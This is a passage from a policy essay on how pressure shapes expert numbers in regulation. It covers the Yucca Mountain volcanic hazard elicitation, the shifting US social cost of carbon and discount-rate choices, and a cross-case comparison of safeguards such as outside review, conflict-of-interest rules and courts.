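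DOE then had to predict what an eruption would do to the waste. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Nuclear Waste* (2004), the transcript of a meeting in Las Vegas, John Trapp of the NRC's staff described how magma could break open the waste containers and carry radioactive material into a column of ash. Wind would usually blow the ash away from the nearest residents, but streams and later winds could bring some of it back, and people could breathe it in. In its own calculations, the NRC's staff assumed that containers hit by magma would give no protection at all.

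Under the rules, DOE could also confine its volcanic analysis for the period after 10,000 years to magma that hit the repository directly. In the separate tests for groundwater and for people who might drill into the site, the NRC's earlier rule required DOE to ignore anything with less than 1 chance in 10 of happening over 10,000 years, which excluded volcanoes.

An event's probability still matters above the cutoff, because the predicted dose is weighted by it. If ash from an eruption gave a neighbor 10,000 millirem of radiation a year and never became less dangerous, the panel's mean would imply an expected dose of 1.5 millirem a year by the end of 10,000 years, a tenth of the legal limit of 15. A chance of 1 in 10 million per year would imply 10 millirem, and 1 in a million about 100, well over the limit. A probability below the cutoff would have saved DOE a great deal of analysis, but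 opponents needed a much higher one to show that the site was unsafe.

The NRC's staff found in 2014 that DOE had shown compliance with the safety requirements for the period after the repository closed (Dillon, 2014, *Yucca Mountain Design Meets NRC Regulatory Requirements, SER Volume Three Says*). The staff still didn't recommend allowing construction, because the government lacked water rights and full control of the land (Pahrump Valley Times, *Report gives Yucca positive review, stops short of full endorsement*). By then the project had stalled for other reasons. DOE had moved to withdraw its application, Congress had stopped funding the review, and nearly 300 formal objections had been filed (Nuclear Engineering International).

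### Rival estimates and new data

The main parties agreed that volcanoes belonged in the analysis. Trapp told the 2004 meeting that DOE, the State of Nevada and the NRC had all produced models with results above the cutoff, though they argued a good deal about how far. The NRC's staff used 1 in 10 million per year, nearly seven times the panel's mean. *The Geologic Basis for Volcanic Hazard Assessment* (Perry and Youngs, 2002) reports that most independent estimates fell between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion.

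Nevada's scientists thought DOE had taken too narrow a view of the region's geology. Eugene Smith, a volcanologist who advised the state, told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that earthquakes and eruptions had to be considered together because faults can become channels for lava. Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, objected that DOE had left out the Death Valley volcanic field and had relied on 5 million years of eruptions when it had data for 11 million. The 1996 results give little support to the objection about the shorter record, because the experts who considered the past 10 million years got slightly lower probabilities from the longer record.

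Some studies suggested that the chance of a volcanic dike cutting through the repository could be as high as 1 in a million per year. Neil Coleman, who worked for the NRC's advisory committee, and two colleagues calculated that at that rate, 11 million years of volcanic activity should have sent about 11 dikes through the planned repository area. Nobody has found one there, so Coleman and his colleagues concluded that the rate could not be above 2 in 10 million per year. The absence of known dikes is strong evidence against a long-term average of 1 in a million, but weaker evidence against a temporary increase.

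A magnetic survey completed in 1999 suggested that more old volcanoes might lie buried near the mountain, according to *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation*. The 1996 panel had already allowed for a few buried volcanoes. One analysis found up to twelve possible new ones and calculated that they could raise the hazard by 40 percent, to roughly 2 in 100 million. That increase is small compared with the experts' uncertainty, but a similar error in the other direction would have put the 1996 mean below the cutoff.

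DOE commissioned a more detailed survey, drilled into some of the suspected volcanoes and held a second elicitation. It sent the NRC a report on the update in November 2008, according to the agency's *Transmittal of Second Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis Update (Pvha-u) Report* (2008). DOE had submitted its license application that June.

### What the procedure protected

The elicitation protected well against a single dominant expert. If DOE had consulted only Duffield, it would have had a case for ignoring volcanoes, while Thompson alone would have given it a figure more than twice the panel's. Private interviews also made it harder for a forceful colleague to impose his view, although he could still try to persuade the others at the workshops.

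The procedure also revealed the experts' reasoning. The report shows that Duffield's figure was low because he expected the future to resemble the most recent past and confined most eruptions to Crater Flat. Critics can challenge those assumptions without guessing what they were. Nuclear facilities elsewhere in the United States and in several other countries have since used the same general method, according to Coppersmith.

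DOE, the sponsor, still chose the question. It asked for the chance that magma would enter the repository, counting underground dikes as well as eruptions at the surface. When the organizers treated each volcanic event as a single point and counted only those inside the repository or within 250 meters of its edge, the combined mean fell to 5.7 in a billion. This narrower definition would have put the result below the cutoff without changing anyone's view of the geology. DOE's broader definition was more realistic, since a dike can damage waste far from the volcano it feeds. But if DOE had chosen the question badly, the experts' care in answering it would not have protected the public.

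DOE had less control over which volcanoes counted, because each expert chose his own region. Fisher's estimate, for example, rose when he used a region that included two distant volcanic fields. DOE did decide the size and shape of the repository. Its later documents give the 1996 mean as 1.6 in 100 million (*Update to the Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis, Yucca Mountain, Nevada*) or 1.7 in 100 million, probably because DOE had changed the repository's layout.

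The pool of experts is a more serious weakness. The organizing team that chose the panel included two DOE employees, one of whom had a formal role in the selection. Those who declined to join over possible conflicts of interest included people from the University of Nevada, where some of the state's scientific advisers worked, and from the research center that served the NRC. But Crowe, who had worked on the question for DOE, joined the panel. Researchers from the university and the research center presented their models at the workshops but had no say in the final number.

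Crowe's estimate made almost no difference, since the mean of the other nine is also 15 in a billion. He may have had more influence through a 1995 review of the evidence that he led, which the organizers made available to the panel. Nearly all the other experts were new to the local data. Ten people who learn about a site from the same material can share its mistakes, and averaging their answers does not remove those mistakes. When the organizers asked whether the panel represented the wider scientific community, its members said yes, but panel members can't easily tell who is missing.

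### Looking for an effect of the cutoff

There is no evidence that the cutoff influenced any expert's judgment. Coppersmith and Perman describe the elicitation but don't discuss the cutoff. EPA did not issue its Yucca Mountain standards until 2001, but its 1985 guidance for other waste repositories had used the same figure, so some of the experts may have known the cutoff.

The estimates don't suggest that anyone aimed for one side of the line. The two closest to it, from Kuntz and Crowe, fall on opposite sides, and the others are widely spread. But ten estimates are too few to reveal a slight bias. During his interview, an expert would have found it hard to aim for a particular result, because his answers went into a calculation with many weighted alternatives. It would have been easier after the fourth workshop, when he had seen his preliminary result and could still revise his assumptions.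 Comparing each expert's preliminary and final estimates would be the most direct test.

DOE would probably have gained little from a slightly lower number. The NRC's staff had its own estimate, which was well above the cutoff. A panel mean of 9 in a billion would also have been a weak argument for ignoring volcanoes, because the panel's range would still have extended far above 10 in a billion.

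## The US social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the damage from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide. Unlike the volcano experts' probability, which applied to one site, it has been used in dozens of US rules, on everything from power plants to walk-in freezers. New administrations replaced or withdrew it in 2017, 2021 and 2025. In 2017 and 2021 they kept the same climate models but changed how much weight the calculation gives to harm to future generations and to people in other countries.

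### From a ton of gas to a dollar figure

The figure is meant to cover every effect of the extra ton, good or bad, including those on crops, health, flood damage and heating bills. But according to EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), the models leave out effects that researchers cannot yet estimate, which amounts to counting them as zero.

Economists start with a model that projects population, economic growth and emissions as far as the year 2300. It converts the emissions into warming and the warming into money losses. They run it once as it stands and once with extra carbon dioxide in a chosen year, and the difference is the damage the extra gas does in each later year. They then discount these damages, which means reducing each one according to how far off it is, and add them up:

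present value = future damage ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

The usual reasons for discounting are that money invested today grows and that people in the future will probably be richer. For most rules, the rate matters only moderately. Damage of $100 five years from now has a present value of $86 at a 3 percent rate and $71 at 7 percent. If the damage is a century away, the values are $5.20 and 12 cents. Most of the warming from carbon dioxide lasts for well over a thousand years, so the rate matters far more for the social cost of carbon.

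To use the figure, an agency multiplies it by the tons of emissions a rule would avoid. The Department of Energy did this in 2014 for its efficiency standards on walk-in coolers and freezers, according to *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The department multiplied the tons avoided in each year by that year's value per ton, then discounted the results.

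### The value under each administration

The table gives the main values for a ton emitted in 2020. The differences in price year are too small to affect the comparison.

| Administration | Value per metric ton | Price year | Discount rate | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama (2016 update) | $50 | 2018 | 3% | Worldwide |
| Trump, first term | $7 or $1 | 2016 | 3% or 7% | United States |
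| Biden, from 2021 | $51 | 2020 | 3% | Worldwide |
| Biden, EPA's 2023 value | $190 | 2020 | 2% | Worldwide |
| Trump, from 2025 | None | – | – | – |

The first Trump administration's values come from EPA's (2019) analysis of a rule on coal-fired power plants. Mondaq's *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* gives the interim figure of $51, which was mostly the Obama value adjusted for inflation. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group critical of climate regulation, lists EPA's 2023 values by year, starting with $190 for 2020.

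The Office of Senator Whitehouse (2020), which opposed the 2017 cut, cited a fall from $45 to as little as $1. That drop combines the effects of a higher discount rate and of counting only US damage. GAO compared $50 with $7, keeping the discount rate at 3 percent to isolate the effect of counting only US damage.

### One rule, six answers

EPA's 2019 analysis of the Affordable Clean Energy rule shows how much the estimated climate benefit depends on these two choices. The rule, which replaced President Obama's Clean Power Plan, aimed to make coal plants slightly more efficient. EPA expected it to cut the power sector's carbon dioxide emissions by 0.7 percent in 2025, at a cost of $290 million that year. The table shows the estimated climate benefit for 2025 in 2016 dollars.

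| Discount rate | US damage only | Worldwide damage |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $13 million | $70 million |
| 3% | $81 million | $590 million |
| 2.5% | $120 million | $870 million |

The rule's climate benefits alone exceed its cost in only two of the six cases. All six use the same three models, the same assumptions about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and the same reduction in emissions. Lowering the discount rate from 7 to 3 percent multiplies the US benefit by about six. Counting benefits to the whole world at 3 percent then multiplies the result by about seven.

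The Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank at New York University that opposed the changes, said the changes hid roughly 98 percent of expected climate damage. The table supports the arithmetic, since $13 million is about 2 percent of $590 million. But the percentage assumes that a 3 percent discount rate and worldwide damage are the correct starting point, and the two sides disagree about that.

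EPA used US damage discounted at 3 and 7 percent for its main results and put the other figures in an appendix. Although it published these figures, it said it was not relying on any of them to justify the rule, because the relevant part of the Clean Air Act did not require a comparison of costs and benefits.

### How much of the rise to $190 was science

The 2017 cut involved no new climate science, but for the 2023 increase EPA adopted a newer climate model, new projections of population and income, and three new ways of estimating damage, as well as lower discount rates.

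Values for a ton emitted in 2030 show roughly how much of the increase came from the new models and how much from lower discount rates. The older models gave about $60 at a 3 percent rate and $89 at 2.5 percent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), EPA's new method gave $140 at 2.5 percent. At 2 percent it gave $230. The new models therefore multiplied the value by about 1.6, and the lower rates multiplied it by about 2.4. This comparison may understate the effect of discounting, because EPA's new rates also decline over time.

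EPA based the lower discount rate on evidence about market interest rates, so the choice was not purely a matter of values either. The White House budget office also revised its general guidance in 2023, recommending a rate of 2 percent for long-term effects and counting climate damage worldwide. In the previous version, from 2003, the office had set default rates of 3 and 7 percent and told agencies to focus on effects within the United States.

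### The working group and its advisers

Before 2009, agencies chose their own estimates from the academic literature, which ranged from $0 to $159 a ton. The White House then convened an interagency working group to set common values. Its members came from White House offices and from departments such as Energy, Transportation and the Treasury, so it was not an independent panel of scientists. EPA staff ran the models, but the full group chose the discount rates and decided to count worldwide damage.

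The group also asked the National Academies to review its method, and they published their recommendations in January 2017. They advised building the estimate from separate modules that specialists could update, and linking the discount rate to uncertainty about economic growth. They also warned that a sound domestic figure would have to include how migration and instability abroad affect Americans, which the existing models did not capture well.

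Two months later, President Trump disbanded the group and withdrew its estimates. EPA called its replacement values interim and said that better ones would take the Academies' advice into account. But in 2020 GAO found that no federal agency was responsible for acting on the advice. GAO recommended that the budget office assign the task, and the office did not comment.

Much of the work continued outside government, notably at the research institute Resources for the Future. President Biden re-established the working group in 2021, and EPA used the institute's projections and one of its damage models in the 2023 report. In EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), the economist Maureen Cropper, one of the outside reviewers, wrote that EPA had carried out all of the Academies' short-term recommendations. Cropper had co-chaired the Academies' committee, so she knew what it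 had asked for, but she was also assessing the use of her own advice.

In January 2025, on his first day back in office, Trump disbanded the group again.

### In court

Federal use of the social cost of carbon began with a lawsuit. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had acted arbitrarily when it set fuel economy standards without putting a dollar value on the carbon dioxide emissions they would prevent. The court said that uncertainty about the right value did not justify using zero.

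Courts later disagreed about which figure agencies could use and who could challenge it. In 2016 the Seventh Circuit upheld the Energy Department's use of a value that counted worldwide damage in a rule on commercial refrigerators. In 2020 a federal judge in California rejected the repeal of a rule on methane leaks from oil and gas wells, partly because the government had counted only domestic damage. In February 2022 a federal judge in Louisiana blocked the Biden administration's interim values at the request of states that produce oil and gas. An appeals court suspended that order within weeks and later held that the states, like the tobacco companies in the D.C. Circuit case, lacked standing. The states could challenge only particular rules that used the values.

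### Withdrawing the number

The second Trump administration told agencies to largely stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions, rather than giving them a lower figure to use. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025), Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, wrote that the occasions for doing so would be "few to none". Agencies that had to count emissions under existing court rulings should count the tons but not convert them to dollars. Where a law plainly required more, they should do the minimum, normally counting only US damage.

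Clark anticipated the Ninth Circuit's precedent. He wrote that he knew of no Supreme Court decision requiring agencies to put a value on emissions. If an appeals court had read a law to require it, he wrote, an affected agency should ask the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", a doctrine under which the government declines to follow an appeals court's reasoning in other cases.

His main reason was that the uncertainties were too great and that dollar figures would mislead the public. Most of the uncertainties he listed concerned economics, such as future growth, technology and the discount rate. But the first on his list was whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. The first Trump administration's analysis had not questioned this, so the dispute had spread from value judgments to climate science.

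Uncertainty is a good reason to publish a range of estimates but a weak reason to publish none. If an analysis gives costs in dollars but omits the dollar benefit of cutting emissions, a reader who compares the totals will in effect value that benefit at zero, which almost none of the estimates support.

The figure is still used outside the federal government. GAO found in 2020 that several states used values based largely on the earlier federal ones, and Virginia's governor included the concept in a new energy plan in 2026, according to *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* (Pope, 2026).

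### Fine particles and ozone

In January 2026 EPA applied a similar approach to ordinary air pollution. In a rule on gas-burning turbines, it stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It would still report the tons of pollution avoided, according to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026). The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reported that an internal email extended the change to all proposals from EPA's air office, including the planned repeal of greenhouse gas limits for power plants. The change does not directly affect the national limit for fine particles, which EPA must set without considering cost.

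EPA said its past figures had given a "false sense of precision", especially now that pollution has fallen so far. A spokesperson told Axios that not putting a dollar value on health did not mean ignoring it. EPA promised to resume assigning dollar values once it had better models (Axios, *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026).

At a 3 percent discount rate, EPA estimated that the 2019 coal plant rule would cost $1.6 billion through 2037 and produce $640 million in climate benefits within the United States. It estimated the health benefits from cleaner air at $4.0 to $9.8 billion, which alone exceeded the costs. Under the instructions now in force, an analyst would report the $1.6 billion cost but no dollar value for either kind of benefit.

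EPA's concern about precision is still serious, because its scientists are less sure how many deaths fine particles cause where the air is already fairly clean. But in 2019 the agency showed this uncertainty by recalculating the benefits on the assumption that particles cause no deaths below the legal limit. The rule's net result then ranged from a loss of $330 million to a gain of $1.3 billion. Readers could see that the case for the rule depended heavily on a disputed assumption, which they can't see when the agency gives no estimate.

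Opponents may find the change hard to challenge. Jeff Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under President George W. Bush and now works at the law firm Bracewell, said that the agency has to consider both costs and benefits but that courts have not told it how (Bracewell, 2026).

### Who should choose the discount rate

No measurement can establish how much people today owe to people in 2150, or how much Americans should spend to prevent floods in Bangladesh. EPA acknowledged in 2019 that the range of discount rates partly reflects "different policy or value judgements". A president who campaigned on these questions arguably has a better claim to answer them than unelected economists, and voters can replace a president whose answers they dislike. Officials also set the Obama and Biden values, so it would be inconsistent to call the 2017 values political and the 2021 values scientific.

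A similar democratic argument supports counting only domestic damage. In a footnote to its 2019 analysis, EPA explained that a government has authority only over its own residents, who have agreed to make decisions together under common rules. The Institute for Energy Research accepted that there was a strong case for considering worldwide damage, but argued that cost-benefit analysis is mainly meant to show US policymakers how a rule affects Americans. It wanted agencies to publish both figures.

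The argument from consent doesn't explain why the domestic figure includes Americans who are not yet born, since they have not agreed to anything either. Supporters of a worldwide figure also argue that it serves American interests, because other countries may cut their own emissions if the United States counts the harm it does to them. How far they would do so is an empirical question, and a government that doubts they would can reasonably choose the domestic figure.

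Elected officials also have no special authority over the technical parts of the choice. The 7 percent rate represents the average return on private investment, but the models express climate damage as lost consumption, and an article in Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future, called combining the two inconsistent for that reason. Similarly, EPA's domestic figure relied partly on an assumption that 10 percent of the damage in one model would fall on the United States, and it largely left out the spillovers from abroad that the Academies had said a domestic estimate would need to include.

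The argument that elected officials should control the number supports the 2017 change better than the later withdrawals. In 2019 EPA used the president's preferred assumptions but also published results under the alternatives, so anyone who disagreed with him could find the result they thought right. If an administration removes the number altogether, voters cannot see what value it has placed on the harm from carbon emissions.

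Britain and France have another way of separating political decisions from technical analysis. Their governments openly decide how much to cut by setting a national emissions target, and analysts then calculate the cost of avoiding the last ton needed to reach it. Nobody has to estimate the damage a ton will cause in 2200. In the United States, Congress could write a discount rate or a value per ton into law, which would be much harder for the next president to reverse than an executive order.

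## What the seven cases share and where they differ

In the table, the fifth column covers changes to the number in official use, whatever the reason for them.

| Case | Tie to a decision | Who pressed | When | Did the number change? | What limited the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC summaries | Reference in climate talks | Member governments | Review, approval and scheduling | Some figures dropped, others added | Summary must agree with the chapters |
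| Ethylene oxide | Close to a cutoff | Companies and Texas, later EPA's leaders | Mostly once rules relied on the value | No, but EPA proposes not to rely on it for sterilizers | EPA's written replies, a court, outside review of the Texas value |
| Formaldehyde | Close to a cutoff | Industry, later EPA's leaders | During and after the assessment | EPA has proposed a replacement | Outside review, until 2025 |
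| US advisory committees | Advice, which EPA must answer on air pollution | Tobacco companies, three administrations | Appointment and dismissal of members | Soot limit fell from 12 to 9 | Duty to explain, courts |
| Reactor accidents | Reference in 1975, cost-benefit input by 2012 | The study's sponsor, later industry and campaigners | Before, during and after the study | Not the meltdown estimate, but the NRC disowned the summary | Outside review |
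| Yucca Mountain | Cutoff | Nevada and Clark County | After the experts reported | The 1996 estimate did not | Published individual estimates |
| Social cost of carbon | Cost-benefit input | Presidents, states, campaigners | Mostly at changes of administration | Yes, repeatedly | Courts, now and then |

Outsiders seldom changed a number by arguing about it. Chemical companies contested the ethylene oxide value for years and lost in court, and the arguments of Nevada's scientists did not change the volcano estimate. Large changes usually came after people who wanted a different number took charge of the agency responsible for it. Outsiders can also join the agency, as two former employees of the American Chemistry Council did at EPA.

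### Where pressure enters

The cases show seven points at which somebody can influence a panel's number or its effect:

- Question: the sponsor decides what the experts estimate. If the Department of Energy had counted only volcanoes at the Yucca Mountain repository itself, the result would have fallen below the cutoff.
- Membership: officials choose and dismiss the experts. The legal scholar Wagner (1995), in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, describes a congressional investigation in the 1980s into an alleged list of more than 90 EPA advisers, sorted by their attitudes to regulation.
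- Method: a different model can give a different answer from the same data, as Texas's did for ethylene oxide.
- Wording: the summary of the 1975 reactor study compared accidents with meteorites and counted only the early deaths.
- Timing: governments have delayed agreement on when the next IPCC reports will appear.
- Funding: whoever pays can stop paying. Congress cut off money for the licensing review of Yucca Mountain.
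- Later use: officials can leave a number alone and suspend its consequences, as President Trump did when he exempted sterilizers from new limits.

Attacking a method requires a scientific reason that other scientists can examine, whereas dismissing a committee, withholding money or granting an exemption requires only authority. A party with political power and a weak scientific case therefore has good reason to avoid attacking the method.

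### Do higher stakes bring more pressure?

The seven cases do not consistently show more pressure where the legal tie is tighter. Yucca Mountain had the tightest tie, a numerical cutoff in a regulation, yet there is no sign that anybody pressured the ten experts. IPCC summaries bind no government, but governments sent nearly 5,000 comments on the draft of one summary. Pressure seems to depend more on what someone could gain from a different number. The Department of Energy had little to gain from a volcano estimate just below the cutoff, whereas negotiators may cite an IPCC finding against a country for years.

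Comparisons within a case are more informative than comparisons between cases, because the hazard and most of the parties stay the same. Governments accept the IPCC's long chapters without discussing individual lines, then fight over a summary of the same science. But the rules also give them far more say over the summary, so this contrast doesn't show how much of the fighting comes from stronger motives and how much from greater opportunity.

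Comparing passages within a single summary largely avoids that problem. Bayer and Crippa (2025), in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, divided the draft of the 2022 mitigation summary into 40 passages and examined which governments commented on each. Three passages dealt mainly with carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide and stores it underground, and four with farming, forests and other land use. Governments of countries with large industrial sectors were more likely to comment on carbon capture, and those of countries with large farm sectors on land use. In both cases, governments of countries where the sector was one standard deviation larger than average were about 40 percentage points more likely to comment. Governments of countries that eat a lot of beef were about 15 points more likely to comment on the land use passages. Small island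 states were also about 15 points more likely to comment on carbon capture, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

Norway and Saint Lucia made opposing requests about one sentence in the draft, which said industry would need carbon capture "for remaining CO2", meaning whatever was left after other cuts. Oil-rich Norway asked the authors to delete the quoted words, which would have removed the suggestion that capture was only for the remainder. Saint Lucia, a small island state, wanted a note on the technology's possible drawbacks. According to Crippa and Bayer's data, the authors did not make Norway's change.

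Countries with more oil wealth per person also commented more on the summary as a whole. An increase of one standard deviation in oil wealth went with about a third more comments. But the model does badly at the extreme, predicting about 13 comments per passage from Saudi Arabia, which sent about five per passage (roughly 200 in all, by the count in the researchers' later paper).

Bayer and Crippa do not claim to have shown cause and effect. A country with a large farm sector probably also employs more people who know about farming, and the model adjusts for a country's overall scientific output but not for its expertise in a particular subject. Still, the rules and the deadline were the same for every passage, so this is the best evidence in the seven cases that pressure rises with the stakes. Those stakes were economic and diplomatic, since no passage had legal force.

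The timing of the ethylene oxide dispute supports the same conclusion. The timing of Texas's rival value is better evidence than that of the lawsuits, because the state could have produced a value at any time, but nobody could sue until EPA used its number in a rule.

In 2026, EPA appointed academic researchers to its general Science Advisory Board but not to its clean-air committee, which also fits the hypothesis. But the agency had dismissed the members of both bodies a year earlier, so the general board's weaker legal role had not protected it.

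All of this evidence comes from disputes that somebody thought worth studying. IRIS assessed more than 500 chemicals, and few of them became famous. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 500 numbers closely tied to regulation drew serious pressure, as did 5 of 50 loosely tied ones, a rate of 10 percent in both groups. A researcher who collected only the 55 disputes would find ten closely tied numbers for every loosely tied one, and might wrongly conclude that the tie had caused the pressure. A proper test would start from a list of all the numbers, including those from panels that faced no pressure.

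Numbers without legal force can attract serious interference too. The World Bank found irregularities in the data behind its Doing Business rankings, which compared countries by how easy they made it to run a company. Bayer and Crippa attribute the irregularities to pressure from several governments, including China's. The rankings imposed no obligations, but a low position could damage a country's reputation.

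Weak advice may also escape pressure because its audience can ignore it. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* (Andresen, Baral and colleagues, 2018) recounts that an international scientific council warned in 1900 that whalers were killing too many large whales, and the whaling nations carried on as before. The paper compared advisory committees in six areas of international environmental policy and found that governments were less likely to follow advice when political conflict was intense and the science uncertain. Intense conflict could also lead people to attack the experts, whether or not their number has legal force. The seven cases do not show how much of the pressure comes from political conflict and how much from the legal tie.

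### Telling correction from concealment

Pressure applied for selfish reasons can still improve a number, so motive is a poor test of whether it did. A change counts as correcting an error if the reason given for it survives checking by people with no stake in the outcome, and if readers can see at least as much of the evidence as before. Removing a finding that nobody has shown to be wrong is concealment.

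The campaign against the 1975 reactor study meets both conditions. The study's critics included committed opponents of the nuclear industry, but a review group that included past defenders of the study confirmed that it had understated its uncertainty. The original study remained available, along with a public account of its faults.

The removal of emissions charts from the IPCC's 2014 mitigation summary fails the test. No independent check had found the data wrong, and readers of the summary lost the figures. Bayer and Crippa think governments probably feared that the charts would set a precedent for obligations to cut emissions or pay for cuts elsewhere. Objections to how the charts grouped countries had some merit, but they were a reason to print a second grouping beside the first.

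Some changes rest on value judgments that no reviewer can settle, so they have to be assessed mainly by the second condition. EPA's 2019 analysis of the coal plant rule meets that condition because the agency also published the climate benefits under assumptions the president had rejected, but the 2025 instruction to largely stop putting a dollar value on emissions does not.

Outside reviewers supported one part of the formaldehyde proposal, dropping the uncertainty factor for irritation, but no panel had reviewed the limit that EPA chose in place of the cancer value.

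Much depends on who checks the science. In *The Perils of Relying on Interested Parties to Evaluate Scientific Quality*, Wagner (2005) argues that contests between interest groups tend to produce unproductive criticism of studies, before judges and officials who sometimes lack the scientific competence to decide. Scientists, by contrast, insist on reviewers with no stake in the outcome. The ethylene oxide dispute supports her argument, since the judges left the scientific question open, while the National Academies committee could identify specific faults in the Texas method.

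### Policy choices presented as science

Wagner's 1995 article offers an explanation of why so many of these disputes take a scientific form. It starts from what the physicist Alvin Weinberg called "trans-science", questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. How a chemical affects people at very low doses is usually one of them, because testing this would take millions of animals. In one exercise on the solvent perchloroethylene, experts considered two options for each of three such questions. The highest resulting risk estimate was 35,000 times the lowest, equivalent to a factor of about 33 for each choice.

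An agency choosing among such options can admit that the choice is partly one of policy, or it can present the result as what the science shows. Wagner calls the second a "science charade" and argues that officials would be irrational to avoid it. An open policy choice invites political attack, while technical language means fewer people can object. Courts ask for detailed technical explanations and then tend to defer to them. Companies and campaigners also argue in scientific terms, because accusing an agency of bad science hurts it more than complaining about its priorities.

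In the worst version, officials decide first and look for supporting science afterward. Wagner's main example is an earlier reversal on formaldehyde. In 1982 EPA declined to regulate the chemical, and John Todhunter, the official who wrote the memo justifying the decision, insisted that risk assessment was a scientific matter. But the memo departed from EPA's usual assumptions about cancer without explaining why, and the agency had dropped formaldehyde as a priority seven months before he wrote it. In 1984, under a new Administrator, EPA reversed the decision on the same evidence. The 2025 reversal looks similar, since it too followed a change of leadership rather than new evidence.

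Overstated science can also favor stricter rules. In the 1970s EPA supported its limits on sulfur dioxide with a large health study that a panel of scientists later judged useless for determining the precise level at which pollution was harmful. Congress did not accuse the agency of deliberate manipulation.

If Wagner is right, the charade should be most common where the law stops officials from giving their real reasons. The cases fit this fairly well. EPA may not consider cost when it sets the soot limit or decides whether formaldehyde poses an unreasonable risk, and successive administrations defended very different results on both as readings of the science. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could weigh cost openly, so it did not need to dispute the accident probabilities when it rejected reactor filters. At Yucca Mountain, regulators had already made the policy choice when they wrote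 the cutoff, which left the experts with a scientific question about volcanoes.

The social cost of carbon fits Wagner's description less well, at least until recently, because EPA openly acknowledged in 2019 that the discount rate involves value judgments. The White House's appeal to uncertainty in 2025 is a closer match.

Her account can also make the disputes look more political than they are. Her evidence for deliberate charades comes largely from the early Reagan years, the best documented period. Some of the contested choices also have better and worse scientific answers. For example, Texas's adjusted graph for ethylene oxide was wrong regardless of one's views on regulation.

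### Scientists who understate

A published number may be too low even without outside pressure. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) argues that scientists tend toward "erring on the side of least drama". Their profession values restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. In its 2001 report, for example, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimeters a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimeters a year. For its 2007 report, the IPCC had no reliable model of how the flow of polar ice might speed up, so it left that possibility out of its figures and projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimeters by 2100. Soon afterward, some scientists published estimates as high as two meters.

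Outside attacks can reinforce the habit. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The rest of the winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and a *Washington Times* editorial accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman responded that the agency would issue no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that climate scientists' best guesses had often been worse than what the IPCC published.

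The attacks and the habit push in the same direction, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Brysse and colleagues cite the extinction of the dinosaurs as a case without political pressure. No industry had a stake in whether a meteorite was responsible, yet many geologists resisted the idea, partly because it seemed too dramatic. This shows that professional habit can be enough to make scientists resist a dramatic conclusion, though not that it explains the IPCC's figures.

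The climate record is also less one-sided than the phrase suggests. The IPCC's first report predicted too much warming, and its later temperature projections were about right. Harvard researcher Alexis Berg made a related objection in Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, writing that climate scientists had made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s.

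The closest parallel outside climate science is the treatment of harms that are hard to quantify. EPA left leukemia out of its cancer value for formaldehyde, and models of climate damage leave out many effects. In both cases, caution about the evidence made the danger look smaller.

But EPA's cancer assessors usually err the other way and, when in doubt, assume that small doses do harm. The direction of scientific caution therefore depends on whether a profession is more afraid of raising a false alarm or of missing a real danger. The reactor study fits the theory least, since it put the chance of a meltdown far higher than many nuclear experts had assumed.

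### What the safeguards did

Andresen and colleagues concluded that the design of an advisory committee matters but is seldom decisive. The seven cases suggest that this is partly because most safeguards protect what a panel wrote, while few control what officials later do with it.

Outside review was the best at finding mistakes. Reviewers caught the false precision of the reactor study and the faults in Texas's ethylene oxide assessment, but only after the numbers were in circulation. Officials can also pick the review they like. Wagner describes how EPA once relied entirely on one expert panel that supported its policy on carcinogens and ignored others that did not. EPA similarly used its chemicals committee to override the National Academies on formaldehyde. Review also takes time, which Wagner notes is partly why industry often asks for it.

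Conflict-of-interest rules did less, because they can reveal a payment but not whether it changed anyone's opinion. Whoever writes the rules also decides whose money counts as a conflict, and both Congress's rule for the menthol committee and EPA's 2017 ban on grant holders restricted only one side. The rules also don't cover incentives that involve no payment, such as the career advantages that may lead IPCC authors to favor comments from their home governments.

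Publishing each expert's judgment worked well at Yucca Mountain, where it let critics see the basis for each estimate. It may also discourage favoritism, if Crippa and Bayer are right that authors can hide it more easily in team decisions. But a government can also use the names to decide whom to reward or remove, and the alleged list of EPA advisers shows why experts might worry. A panel could keep most of the benefit by publishing every estimate and its full reasoning without names.

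For decades, EPA kept the people who assessed a risk separate from those who decided what to do about it. This protected its toxicity values, because an office that wanted a more convenient value could not produce its own. The separation did not protect the values from the agency's leaders, who could end it because no law required it. The clean-air committee has a basis in law, so EPA could dismiss its members but not abolish it.

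Courts favored agencies that explained their decisions, as the different outcomes for the 2006 and 2024 soot limits show. Court review therefore protects good explanations more reliably than good numbers. Judges also act late, as with the ban on grant holders, or not at all, as with the menthol committee.

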